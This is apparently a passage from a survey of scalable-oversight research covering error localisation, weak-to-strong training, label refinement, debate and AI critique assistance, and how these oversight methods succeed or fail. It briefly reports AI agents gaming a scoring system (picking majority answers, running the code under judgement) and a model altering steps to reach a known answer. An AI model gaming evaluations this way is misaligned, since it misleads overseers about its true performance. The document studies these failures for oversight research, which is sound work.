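In written reasoning, a corrector can point to a faulty step without changing anything. If each step of a ten-step proof is equally likely to contain the first error, a corrector who always names the right step conveys log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits. One who names the right step only 53% of the time, and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random, conveys about 0.8 bits.

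Asking for the first error also makes the unmarked steps easier to interpret. A reviewer who works through the proof in order and marks step 6 has approved steps 1 to 5 and hasn't judged steps 7 to 10.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) made this kind of labelling well known. It compared process supervision, which trains a model on judgements of individual steps, with outcome supervision, which uses only the final answer. According to Recchia and colleagues, the study produced 800,000 human judgements of steps in competition mathematics, and the process-supervised model solved 78% of the test problems, substantially more than the one trained on outcomes.

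Process supervision relies on people being able to judge a step even if they couldn't have produced the whole solution. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested this on simpler problems. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions from a language model on five tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically and keeping track of objects as people swap them. For four tasks, at least three non-experts looked for the first mistake in each solution. For the fifth, matching brackets, a program did most of the labelling.

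The annotators agreed almost perfectly, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.979 and 0.998 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But the researchers had chosen tasks with unambiguous mistakes that anyone could check. The result shows that people can locate errors in long chains of easy steps, but it doesn't show whether they can do so when the steps are too hard for them.

The language models of 2023 did much worse. The best, GPT-4, correctly located the mistake or reported that there was none in 52.9% of cases. Asking models to examine each step separately improved their accuracy on faulty reasoning but made them report more mistakes in sound reasoning. Tyen and colleagues suggest that each extra check is another chance for a false alarm.

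They also tested how much it helps a model to know the location of the first mistake. The model that had written the reasoning kept every step before that mistake, wrote a different version of the faulty step and continued from there, without being told what was wrong. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with randomly chosen locations. The table gives percentages of the answers that were originally wrong or right.

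| Task | Wrong answers repaired, true location | Wrong answers repaired, random location | Right answers spoiled, true location | Right answers spoiled, random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 24 | 12 | 11 | 16 |
| Tracking objects | 44 | 20 | 7 | 7 |
| Logical deduction | 37 | 22 | 11 | 13 |
| Arithmetic | 18 | 11 | 0 | 9 |
| Matching brackets | 18 | 5 | 7 | 16 |

On every task, knowing the true location of the mistake repaired more wrong answers than being given a random location. But random locations achieved about half of the gain on most tasks, so much of the improvement came from trying again. Most wrong answers stayed wrong, so fixing mistakes was also difficult, at least in one attempt, though Tyen and colleagues conclude that finding them is the main obstacle to self-correction.

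Even with the true location, the procedure turned some right answers into wrong ones, because a model can reach the right answer despite a faulty step. Tyen and colleagues calculate that, on the object-tracking task, the procedure would raise a model's accuracy from 50% to 68.6% but lower it from 99% to 92.8%. By the same calculation, it would lower accuracy for any model that starts above about 87%. That threshold is probably higher in practice, since a very accurate model should reach right answers through faulty steps less often.

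In further simulations, correctors sometimes named the wrong step. On most tasks, corrections did more good than harm once the correctors named the right step 60 to 70% of the time, which was more often than GPT-4 did.

### Finding errors with the solution at hand

*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) tested whether a corrector who has the right solution can easily find the error. Six models from 2024 looked for the first error in 1,002 students' solutions to primary-school problems and in a set of faulty solutions to competition problems from Lightman and colleagues' data.

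Without a reference solution, the best model found the first error in 55% of the primary-school solutions and 43% of the competition solutions. With one, it found 64% and 50%. A reference solution often uses a different method from the student's, so the steps don't match. Having each model rewrite the reference to follow the student's approach before looking for the error helped most models, but the best scores were still only 65% and 51%.

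The ability to solve a problem was only weakly related to the ability to find the error in someone else's solution. One model trained specifically for mathematics got worse at finding errors in primary-school solutions when it had the reference. When asked to correct a student's work, it often left the first error in place and changed later steps to reach the known answer. It did this even in a case where it could solve the same step by itself.

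This suggests that giving a person the right answer, or even a full solution, may not be enough to make their corrections precise. They also have to understand how the AI's solution works, which could be difficult if it uses a method they don't know.

When a student had misunderstood the question, models often marked a step well after the misunderstanding. Under first-error labelling, a late mark does more harm than an early one. If the true error is in step 6, marking step 3 penalises a sound step and leaves step 6 unjudged, while marking step 8 approves step 6, so a learner would treat the error as correct reasoning.

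Newer models are better at locating errors. In the 2025 tests by Recchia and colleagues, GPT-4o found the first error in 52% of flawed solutions to problems in mathematics, physics and other technical subjects, and the best model found 75%. When Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) added more recent models to a later version of *FindTheFlaws*, the best found 87%. AI help is therefore more promising for a corrector who can't find the error alone, but these results don't show whether the corrector could tell when that help was wrong.

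### Rejecting an answer for the wrong reason

A judge can reject a flawed answer without noticing what is wrong with it. To measure how often this happens, Recchia and colleagues collected solutions in which experts had found errors. They asked models whether each solution was correct or flawed and, if flawed, what the error was. Another model then decided whether the error a model named matched the one the experts had found.

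The medical solutions were an earlier AI model's answers to exam questions, most of which it had got wrong. In science, experts checked or rewrote flawed solutions to make sure they would fool non-experts. The table shows the results in percent. For medicine, it also includes one clinician's judgement per question for comparison.

| Judge | Medicine: flawed rejected | Medicine: sound rejected | Medicine: true error named | Science: flawed rejected | Science: sound rejected | Science: true error named |
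|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 44 | 8 | 34 | – | – | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24 | 0 | 5 | 68 | 46 | 31 |
| GPT-4o | 48 | 2 | 30 | 75 | 34 | 41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56 | 6 | 36 | 96 | 62 | 53 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79 | 5 | 54 | 92 | 42 | 65 |
| o3-mini | 78 | 0 | 66 | 96 | 45 | 62 |

Every judge rejected more flawed solutions than it could correctly diagnose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected 96% of the flawed science solutions but named the true error in only 53%. It also rejected 62% of the sound ones, so its high score came partly from rejecting most solutions. It was only about 1.5 times as likely to reject a flawed solution as a sound one. Even the weaker model in the earlier break-even example would lose accuracy if it switched answers whenever such a judge objected.

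Some of the gap between rejecting a flawed solution and explaining the flaw comes from how it was measured. Experts can disagree about which step contains the first error, especially when an earlier step is misleading but technically true. In the 2026 version, a strong model saw the sound and flawed science solutions side by side, and its choice of first error still matched the experts' only 79% of the time. A judge that scores 53% is well below that, but the shortfall is smaller than a comparison with 100% suggests.

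The clinicians rejected fewer than half of the flawed answers and named the true error in about a third. This result also needs caution, because two of the doctors who set the standard chose the same answer to only 52% of these questions. By 2026, the best model named the experts' error in 80% of the flawed medical answers.

Errors are harder to find when the conclusion is right. In one programming test, judges read arguments about whether a piece of code worked. When an argument reached the wrong verdict, a human expert named the same flaw as another expert in 60% of cases. When an argument reached the right verdict by faulty reasoning, the rate was 26%. The best model of the 2026 version reached 77% and 40%. In most cases with a right verdict, only one of the two experts noticed any flaw, so some of these flaws may have been debatable.

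Experts found problems in 323 of the 648 arguments that reached the right verdict about the code. So someone who approves an AI's reasoning because they know its answer is right will approve many faulty steps.

### When the parts pass but the whole fails

Conversely, a reviewer can approve every part of an output that is wrong as a whole, even on a task that needs no expertise. Tyen and colleagues' counts imply that annotators marked no step as mistaken in at least 17 of the 255 wrong arithmetic answers. The annotators may all have missed the same mistake, or the final answers may have failed an exact-match test for a reason unrelated to the steps.

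A program can fail even when each of its parts is correct by itself. For example, one function may return a distance in metres to another that expects feet, even though each function matches its description. A program with 100 functions has 4,950 pairs of functions, and a reviewer who understands 30 of the functions understands both members of only 435 pairs, or 9%. Most pairs never interact, but the reviewer may still be able to check far less than 30% of the possible conflicts.

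The program's purpose also isn't contained in any single part. If the shop owner's program lists her largest invoices instead of the overdue ones, a reviewer who checks each function against its description may find nothing wrong. The owner can object, but her objection applies to the whole program, and a learner that attributed the error to one function could easily pick the wrong one.

A local correction can also damage a part that the corrector never looked at. Suppose a function returns prices in cents, and a reviewer notices that an invoice for €50 appears on screen as 5,000. She changes the function to return euros, which fixes the display. But another function, which she doesn't understand, uses the same prices to charge customers' cards and still treats them as cents, so it now charges 50 cents instead of €50.

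The edit improves the part she can see, so a learner that compares only that part before and after the edit will count it as a good correction. If the learner treats her silence as approval, it will also count the payment function as approved, even though her edit broke it. Rerunning the whole program would reveal the problem only if someone tested a payment.

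## Model experiments on a weaker supervisor's choices as training data

Developers usually train a model on thousands of judgements at once, so a supervisor's random mistakes tend to cancel out, as they did for the robot that pooled its orders, but consistent mistakes do not. Suppose a supervisor marks 1,000 proofs as sound or flawed and gets 300 wrong. If all 300 mistakes are on the 400 proofs that use one unfamiliar method, three quarters of the marks on those proofs are wrong, and the model learns to misjudge proofs that use that method.

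A model that outperforms its supervisor may use its own knowledge to infer what the supervisor meant from flawed examples, and do the task properly. Researchers test how often this happens by training a strong model on the answers or choices of a weak one.

### What a strong student recovers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, set the pattern for these experiments. They trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, with some mistakes. They trained a larger model, the student, on those flawed labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find the ceiling it could reach with a perfect supervisor. Their measure of success is

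performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. The research group EleutherAI points out that a student that imitates its supervisor perfectly, flaws included, recovers none of that gap.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and training the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as training the smallest. Burns and colleagues tested them on 22 language tasks with two possible answers to each question, on finding the best first move in chess puzzles, and on predicting which chatbot answers people had preferred in data from ChatGPT's training.

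| Task | Gap recovered by plain training | Effect of the best remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | from about 25% to nearly 80% with the weakest supervisor and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | near 0 with the weakest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps | clear gains, mostly for larger students |
| Preferred chatbot answers | about 10%, almost never over 20% | about 10 to 20 points more |

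Students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting. Results were weakest for chatbot preferences, the task closest to how developers use people's judgements. Burns and colleagues conclude that ordinary training on human feedback will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

They explain the gains by arguing that the student already knows much of what it needs, so the weak labels only have to show which task to do. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) gives a slightly different explanation, that the student and teacher have complementary knowledge. A student that starts at 60% accuracy can reach 75% with a teacher at 70% if each knows things the other doesn't.

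The best remedy on the language tasks was an extra training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. Students trained this way copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. For chess, the researchers trained a chain of models, each labelling examples for a slightly larger one. For the chatbot preferences, they first trained the student to predict the text of the answers, without showing it which answers people had preferred.

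The confidence term suits tasks with a fixed right answer, where a capable student that confidently disagrees with its supervisor is often correct. It would be less suitable for the shop owner's request for a list of overdue invoices. If the model is confident that she should want the largest invoices instead, the term would train it to discount her objection.

### Mistakes that are easy to copy

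The students learned some of their supervisors' mistakes. When the gap between the two models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end. But Burns and colleagues needed the correct answers to find that moment, and a real supervisor wouldn't have them.

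Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, but Burns and colleagues warn that this may be peculiar to their set-up. Their students had learned from text written by people and had little practice in predicting the errors of small language models. A future model may be very good at predicting what people will think and say, including their mistakes. If developers train it on human judgements, it may most easily learn to give the answer a person would give.

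To test how much the type of mistake matters, Burns and colleagues built supervisors that were equally accurate but made different kinds of mistakes. One supervisor used a subset of the student's own features, so the student could reproduce its judgements exactly, and the student hardly improved on it. When they replaced those mistakes with the same number of random ones, the student was much more accurate than its labels. Another supervisor got all the longest questions wrong, which is also an easy pattern to learn, and the student learned these errors faster than it learned a small model's errors.

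They also tried an extreme case, in which every question ended with a sentence giving the supervisor's opinion, so the student could match the labels by repeating it. The average gap recovered fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence term.

No real student would see its supervisor's opinion in every question, so these last figures overstate the problem, but they show that the main results depend on the supervisor being hard to imitate. People's misconceptions are probably easier for a model trained on human writing to predict than a small model's mistakes, so the main results may overstate how well a student would do with human supervisors.

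Burns and colleagues also caution that their students had probably read human discussions of similar questions during their original training, whereas a superhuman model's most useful knowledge may never have appeared in any text. A small experiment with images partly answers this. The students had first learned from unlabelled pictures, and then learned to classify pictures using labels from an older model that was right 56.6% of the time. One student reached 60.7%, against a ceiling of 63.7%, and a stronger one reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%. The students could evidently apply knowledge they had not been taught as a classification task, though the stronger one left more of its ability unused.

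### An automated search for better methods

Later work has mostly kept this design. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), for example, treats these three steps as the usual procedure. The largest reported gain came from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 search for methods by proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing their findings. The supervisor had half a billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred, the kind of task on which Burns and colleagues had recovered least.

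Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered at most 0.23 of the gap. The nine agents reached 0.97 after another five days, at a cost of about $18,000. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same project, reports that the best method also recovered 0.94 of the gap on a mathematics task and 0.47 on a coding task. The second-best method recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made coding performance worse.

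One of the agents' methods, which recovered 0.78, has the student estimate its supervisor's reliability from clues such as the supervisor's confidence and how consistently the strong model answers differently worded versions of the question. It then uses Bayes' rule to combine the supervisor's label with the strong model's own prediction. Suppose the strong model gives answer A a probability of 70%, and the supervisor chooses B. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time on such questions, A is still more likely, at 61%. If the supervisor is right 90% of the time, the probability of A drops to 21%. The student trains on these revised probabilities, and the procedure then updates its estimates of both the supervisor's reliability and the right labels.

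This method is meant to work without the known error rate that the earlier calculations required. But it infers the supervisor's errors largely from disagreements with the strong student model, so it can't easily tell which of the two is wrong. Other methods the agents found also rely on the student's judgement. One, which recovered 0.75, trains only on the half of the labels that best fit how the student already groups similar examples. Labels that correct the student's misconceptions might be among the first discarded.

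The method that estimates reliability did not work at a larger scale. When Wen and colleagues used it to train Claude Sonnet 4 on helpfulness preferences, the score rose by only 0.5 points, which could be chance. The larger model's own preferences between the answers were too weak to correct the labels. Wen and colleagues suspect they asked for those preferences too crudely, since they tried only a forced choice between two options.

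The search also depended on ground truth. The agents never saw the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and get a score computed from those labels. They sometimes exploited the scoring. Anthropic reports that one agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and told the student to choose it without consulting the supervisor. Another ran the code it was supposed to judge and read off the result. The researchers found and disqualified these entries. The 0.97 therefore shows that much better methods exist for this pair of models, but not that agents could find them without scores based on correct answers.

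### Why unreliable comparisons are hard to train on

Weak labels for short answers simplify how models are supervised. Developers often first train a model to imitate demonstrations, then improve it with comparisons between its outputs. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) used unreliable supervision in both stages. A small model wrote the demonstrations, and another version of the same model chose between pairs of answers. The student models were larger, with 7 or 70 billion parameters. The tasks were school mathematics problems, database queries in SQL, and following instructions while refusing unsafe ones.

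After the first stage, the students on every task outperformed the model whose demonstrations they had imitated, but remained well below what they could achieve with correct demonstrations. The comparisons, which should have closed some of the remaining gap, added little or nothing and sometimes made the students worse.

For this second stage, the researchers used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a model more likely to give preferred answers and less likely to give rejected ones. It has the same aim as training with a reward model, but doesn't need a separate one. In effect, it looks for the model that maximises

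inferred reward − β·KL(new model, starting model)

The inferred reward is the score that best explains the comparisons. The second term penalises the model for moving away from the starting model, and β sets the strength of this penalty. Developers include it because an inferred reward is reliable only up to a point. A model trained too far on this reward starts to exploit its errors, so its score rises while its answers get worse. This is called over-optimisation.

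A simple case shows why no choice of β works well here. At the optimum of the formula above, the odds that the student uses one method rather than another are the starting odds multiplied by exp(difference in reward/β). Suppose the student has learned from demonstrations to use a faulty method 90% of the time and the correct method 10% of the time, and the comparisons favour the correct method by a reward of 1. After training, the student uses the correct method only 23% of the time if β is 1, and 86% of the time if β is 0.25.

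On another kind of problem, the student already uses the correct method 90% of the time, but the supervisor mistakenly favours a faulty one by the same amount. With β at 0.25, the student ends up using the faulty method 86% of the time. A penalty this weak allows the supervisor's comparisons to introduce a serious error as well as correct one.

Ye and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics. When they used the correct answers to make every comparison reliable, weaker penalties gave better results. With unreliable comparisons, weak penalties made the student worse, and only a narrow range of strong ones helped. But those strong penalties also prevented the large changes the student needed after learning from flawed demonstrations. Keeping only the 15% of comparisons in which the supervisor was most confident also helped. After one round of DPO, a student's accuracy was 36% with those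 comparisons and 32% with all of them.

### Changing the data instead of the model

Ye and colleagues propose an alternative, iterative label refinement, which uses the comparisons to improve the demonstrations. It splits the demonstrations in half and trains a model on each half. Each model then writes new answers to the questions in the other half, where it can't have memorised the existing answers. The supervisor compares each new answer with the existing demonstration, and the new answer replaces the demonstration if the supervisor prefers it. At most 15% of the demonstrations change in a round, starting with those the supervisor is most confident about. Finally, training restarts from the original model, using the revised set.

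In effect, the supervisor makes replacement corrections without writing them. The table shows the percentage of mathematics problems that a 7-billion-parameter student solved when a 2-billion-parameter model supervised it.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9 | 35.2 | 34.6 | 34.1 |
| DPO, adjusted for noisy comparisons | 35.9 | 35.4 | 35.6 | 35.3 |
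| DPO, comparing new answers with the demonstrations | 36.3 | 36.2 | 35.4 | 34.8 |
| Label refinement | 36.5 | 37.4 | 38.5 | 37.9 |

Label refinement was 3.8 points ahead of ordinary DPO after four rounds. The method in the third row uses the same kind of comparison as label refinement, between an existing demonstration and a new answer, but it got worse with every round. Label refinement's advantage therefore seems to come from how it uses the comparisons rather than from which answers the supervisor compares. The adjustment for noise did little, probably because it assumes random mistakes and this supervisor's mistakes were systematic.

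Label refinement also did better than DPO in mathematics with a 70-billion-parameter student, and on the SQL and instruction-following tasks. Its advantage in mathematics grew as the models got larger. The gains were modest, but they didn't require a more reliable supervisor.

A mistaken comparison does limited damage here because it adds only one bad example to the large set the student learns from. Each round also starts with a fresh model, so the student doesn't inherit errors directly from the previous round's model. DPO keeps adjusting the same model, so its errors can build up.

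Ye and colleagues argue that the demonstrations will improve as long as the supervisor picks the better answer more than half the time, but this is true only while the new answers are at least as good as the old ones. Suppose only the new answer is right in 200 cases, and only the old one in 100. A supervisor who is right 60% of the time repairs 120 demonstrations and spoils 40. After several rounds, the old answers may be better, so that only the new answer is right in 100 cases, and only the old one in 150. The same supervisor then repairs 60 demonstrations and spoils 60, so they stop improving overall.

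The supervisor's choices did help. When Ye and colleagues replaced the same share of demonstrations without consulting the supervisor, the students got worse on every task. When the comparisons were perfectly reliable, students trained on the revised demonstrations came close to the accuracy of a student trained on correct answers, and sometimes exceeded it.

The researchers then replaced the small models with people working under time limits. Online workers had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 answers to everyday instructions, and 30 to 60 seconds to compare each pair of answers. One worker explained a "random forest", a machine-learning method, as a forest that doesn't appear on maps. Another worker later preferred the student's correct explanation, which then replaced the human one. In each of two rounds, people preferred the student's answer with at least moderate confidence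 in more than 20% of cases.

Label refinement again improved the student steadily. DPO improved it quickly before levelling off when the penalty was weak, and slowly when the penalty was strong. Ye and colleagues note that the results look most like their simulations with poor demonstrations and reliable comparisons. People in a hurry wrote poor answers but could still recognise better ones. The study therefore supports the method for correctors who can compare answers but can't write good ones. It doesn't show how the method works with people who can do neither, because a short time limit on an easy task is a poor substitute for a task beyond someone's ability.

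### Letting two models argue

If a supervisor can't tell which answer is better, another model might help by pointing out flaws in one of them. In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks the winner, which gets the reward. The hope is that the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood against a capable opponent looking for mistakes.

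Debate can reduce a long calculation to a few steps that the judge can check. Suppose one model claims to know the total of 1,024 numbers. Its opponent disagrees, so the first model must state the total of each half. The judge checks that the two halves add up to the claimed total, and the opponent picks the half it thinks is wrong. They repeat this with the disputed half, and after ten rounds only one number is left, which the judge can look up. The judge has done ten additions instead of 1,023. If the original total was wrong, at least one half was wrong in every round, so a capable opponent could always pick a wrong half.

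According to *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026), a judge who can do only fairly quick calculations could in principle use this idea to settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, though possibly only after an impractically long time.

The judge must follow the argument, apply the rules and decide the last disputed point correctly, but doesn't need to solve the problem. In the example, the judge needs to have the list of numbers and be able to add. The false total may win if the opponent can't find the false half or if the judge gets the last step wrong.

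### When a critic helps the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether debate helps a weak judge label a stronger model's work more accurately. The test set was 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which requires inferring a rule from examples and applying it to a new grid. One copy of the strong model, the proposer, gave an answer and defended it. Another copy, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. The judge saw the problem, the answer and the arguments, then decided whether the answer was right. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the proposer defended its answer to the judge without a critic.

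The table shows how often each model could solve the problems alone and how much adding the critic changed the judge's score. The score is macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge can't score well by approving everything.

| Debaters | Judge | Debater solves | Judge solves | Change in judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
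| Qwen3.5-122B (code) | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B (code) | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B (code) | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (puzzles) | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (puzzles) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

The critic helped in three pairings and made no clear difference in the other two. With a simpler prompt, the gain in the first pairing was 7.3 points instead of 14.0, so the wording of the instructions also affects the gain.

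Where debate helped, the judges' approval rate for wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while their rejection rate for right answers stayed about the same. This is useful for training because, as Elasky and colleagues point out, rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while failing to reward a right one only wastes an opportunity.

Elasky and colleagues found that for debate to help, the critic had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to check what the critic said. The judge's ability to solve the problems did not determine whether debate helped. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight, but it could use a critic's observation that the proposed rule didn't fit one of the examples.

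Both conditions failed in the two pairings that showed no benefit. The critics were hardly better than the judges at classifying answers, and the judges checked much less once a critic had responded, summarising its disagreement as testimony. Adding a critic can thus reduce a judge's own effort, a danger for any scheme that gives a supervisor help. Because there were only five pairings and both conditions failed together, these results can't show which condition matters more. The three successful pairings also involved the most capable models, which may explain part of the difference.

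Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single critique would have done nearly as well with less effort. These critics were more capable than the judges they helped, unlike the weak critics whose comments strong models used to revise their own answers.

The experiment measured how accurate the labels were but did not train a model on them. A model trained to win a judge's approval might learn to write wrong answers that neither the critic nor the judge can fault. Back-and-forth argument may also help more during such training than it did here. Code and puzzles have answers that a program can check, and Elasky and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for creative writing or experiment design, where a critic's objection may be much harder to verify.

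Earlier results on debate had been mixed. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helped most when the judge couldn't see a text that the debaters could quote, which suggests that some of the benefit came from supplying missing evidence rather than from better checking. They also describe a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues of four oversight games, including debate, finding hidden flaws in code, and the party game Mafia. Engels and colleagues measured the gap between overseer and system in Elo points, which are also used to rate chess players. At a given gap, oversight succeeded most often in debate, but its success rate fell in all four games as the overseen system grew stronger.

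This is compatible with the large gain for Gemini 3 Flash. Elasky and colleagues measured how much a critic improved a judge's labels, while Engels and colleagues measured how often oversight succeeded. A critic may greatly improve a very weak judge's labels and still leave many of them wrong.

### Facts the judge has never learned

The theory behind debate treats the AI's advantage as computational. Lechner and colleagues think the larger advantage is likely to be knowledge of facts about the world that people have not learned. No computer is likely to solve the hardest cases of many mathematical problems quickly. When an AI seems to do so, as AlphaFold does in predicting protein shapes, it has probably learned regularities in the cases that occur in nature.

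This makes the judge's task harder. In the example of the 1,024 numbers, the debate ends with a number that the judge can look up. But suppose two models disagree about whether a new drug will damage the liver, and the dispute depends on a pattern that one of them has learned from millions of molecules. The judge may understand every step of the argument and still be unable to check the pattern. An experiment could settle the question, but debate alone might not.

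Lechner and colleagues use the point to argue that a theory of debate has to explain how models learn. They analyse one part of that problem, but do not prove a result about such facts. In their model, the debaters never see the correct answers and have to use the judge's verdicts to discover how the judge decides, which earlier theory assumed they knew.

Under these conditions, opposing debaters can do worse than cooperating ones. In one example, the right answer to almost every question is "no". The proposer can choose between two arguments, but only one is sure to convince the judge, and which one changes unpredictably from question to question. Even a proposer that always gives the right answer can therefore lose about half of these debates to an opponent that always attacks. In the worst case, debaters that each try only to limit their own avoidable losses get half the answers wrong,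 however long they train, while debaters that work together to find the truth make at most one mistake.

Errors by the judge also lead to more mistakes than wrong labels do in ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label after each prediction. Suppose that debaters who cooperate would make at most d mistakes with a perfect judge, and that the judge then gives k wrong verdicts. Lechner and colleagues prove that, for some problems, any learner will make a number of mistakes proportional to k·d. In ordinary online learning, k wrong labels add a number of mistakes roughly proportional to k. If d is 10 and k is 100, that means on the order of a thousand mistakes with the judge, compared with on the order of a hundred in ordinary online learning.

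They also give a method based on majority voting that keeps the expected number of mistakes below 16·k·d on any problem that debaters can learn with a perfect judge. This limits the damage, but a judge who is wrong 2% of the time may still produce a model that is wrong much more often. These are worst-case results, which assume that the wrong verdicts come at the most harmful moments. A judge's ordinary mistakes may do less damage, but a consistent misconception could be close to the worst case because it would mislead the debaters in the same way whenever the subject came up.

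## Human experiments on judging stronger models with AI critiques

Someone who can't find the fault in a ten-step proof may still be able to confirm it once a critic points it out. If the critic says that step 6 divides by a number that could be zero, the reader only has to check that step. Several experiments have tested whether people judge a model's work better when a critic looks for faults and the person decides which are real.

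Much still depends on the person, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a critic must write one critique of every answer. It names a real fault in 80% of flawed answers, and all its other critiques are mistaken. A person who accepts 90% of the real faults and 30% of the invented ones will reject 78% of flawed answers and 30% of sound ones. In the earlier break-even example, the ratio of those two rates, 2.6, would be high enough for the weaker model to gain from switching answers, but far too low for the stronger one. If the person instead accepts 90% of all critiques, they will reject 90% of both flawed and sound answers, so their verdicts will give no information about which answers are flawed.

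### Finding more flaws in summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) ran an early large test of this idea at OpenAI. They trained language models to imitate critiques that people had written. Annotators then read a summary of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and listed every flaw they could find. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques by the model, which they could accept, edit or ignore.

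Annotators who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws. They took most of the extra flaws directly from the critiques, and edited only 15% of the critiques they used. When the model also wrote the summary, annotators reported flaws in 78% of cases with critiques and 54% without.

A longer list of flaws could mean that annotators had accepted false critiques. To check this, the researchers asked some summary writers to include a flaw that was hard to detect. Annotators found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The writers also judged whether the annotators' critiques were valid. The share of valid critiques hardly changed, at 71% with help and 73% without, while the number of valid critiques per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96 with help.

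Saunders and colleagues say that the task isn't very hard for people, and they had told annotators to read only as much of the text as they needed. The critiques may therefore have made up for limited attention more than for limited ability. The critique model had also learned from the annotators' own critiques, so it was unlikely to point out a flaw that none of them would have thought of. Even with its help, the annotators missed more than half of the planted flaws.

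### Flaws that a model detects but doesn't explain

A critic can help a person only with flaws it describes. Saunders and colleagues therefore compared how well the same model could generate answers, discriminate between good and bad ones, and critique them. The model wrote two answers to each question, and the researchers kept one and measured its quality.

They measured generation by taking the model's first answer without comparing it to another. To measure discrimination, they kept whichever of two answers the model rated as less likely to be flawed. To measure critiquing, they had the model write a critique of each answer, asked people whether the critiques were valid and how serious the flaws were, and kept the answer with the less serious flaw. Always choosing the better answer would score 75% against the first answer, because half the time the better answer is the second, which counts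 as a win, and half the time it is the first, which counts as a tie, or half a win.

The differences between these scores are the generator-discriminator-critique gaps. The gap between discriminating and critiquing matters most for oversight. If people get better answers by choosing with the model's ratings than with its critiques, the model can detect flaws that it doesn't explain. Saunders and colleagues found such a gap on summaries and on a logic puzzle, but the opposite on addition and reading comprehension. On summaries, the gap was about the same size in small and large models, so scale alone may not close it.

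Some of this gap may have little to do with particular flaws. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model might recognise a writer's style and have learned that this writer tends to make mistakes. This could make the model's ratings more accurate without giving a person anything in the answer to check, so someone who sees only the rating has to take it on trust.

### CriticGPT

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the approach to computer code. Their critic, CriticGPT, was an OpenAI model from the GPT-4 family. To create its training data, contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT, described each bug, and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then rated critiques of the altered programs. The researchers trained a reward model on these ratings and trained CriticGPT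 to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

Planting bugs gave the raters a known fault to look for. Without one, they might not have been able to tell whether an obscure complaint was right or notice what a critique left out.

Contractors with a median of five years' experience in Python also wrote critiques. They could run the code, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each example. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than the contractors, and raters preferred the models' critiques more than 80% of the time. On naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred the model's critique 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and to a lesser extent because they didn't know some of the software libraries or the bugs were hard to find.

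But the models also invented more bugs than people did and made more trivial complaints, though CriticGPT did so less than ChatGPT. Longer critiques were more likely to include the real bug but also more likely to include a false one. The researchers could adjust this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing among them with a formula that gave more or less credit for length. They did not know which balance would help annotators most.

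Some contractors edited critiques written by CriticGPT. They often deleted comments and less often added their own. The edited critiques were much more comprehensive than those written by people working alone. They were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's originals, but contained fewer invented bugs. The contractors therefore improved the critiques mainly by removing false complaints, which is the purpose of the approach.

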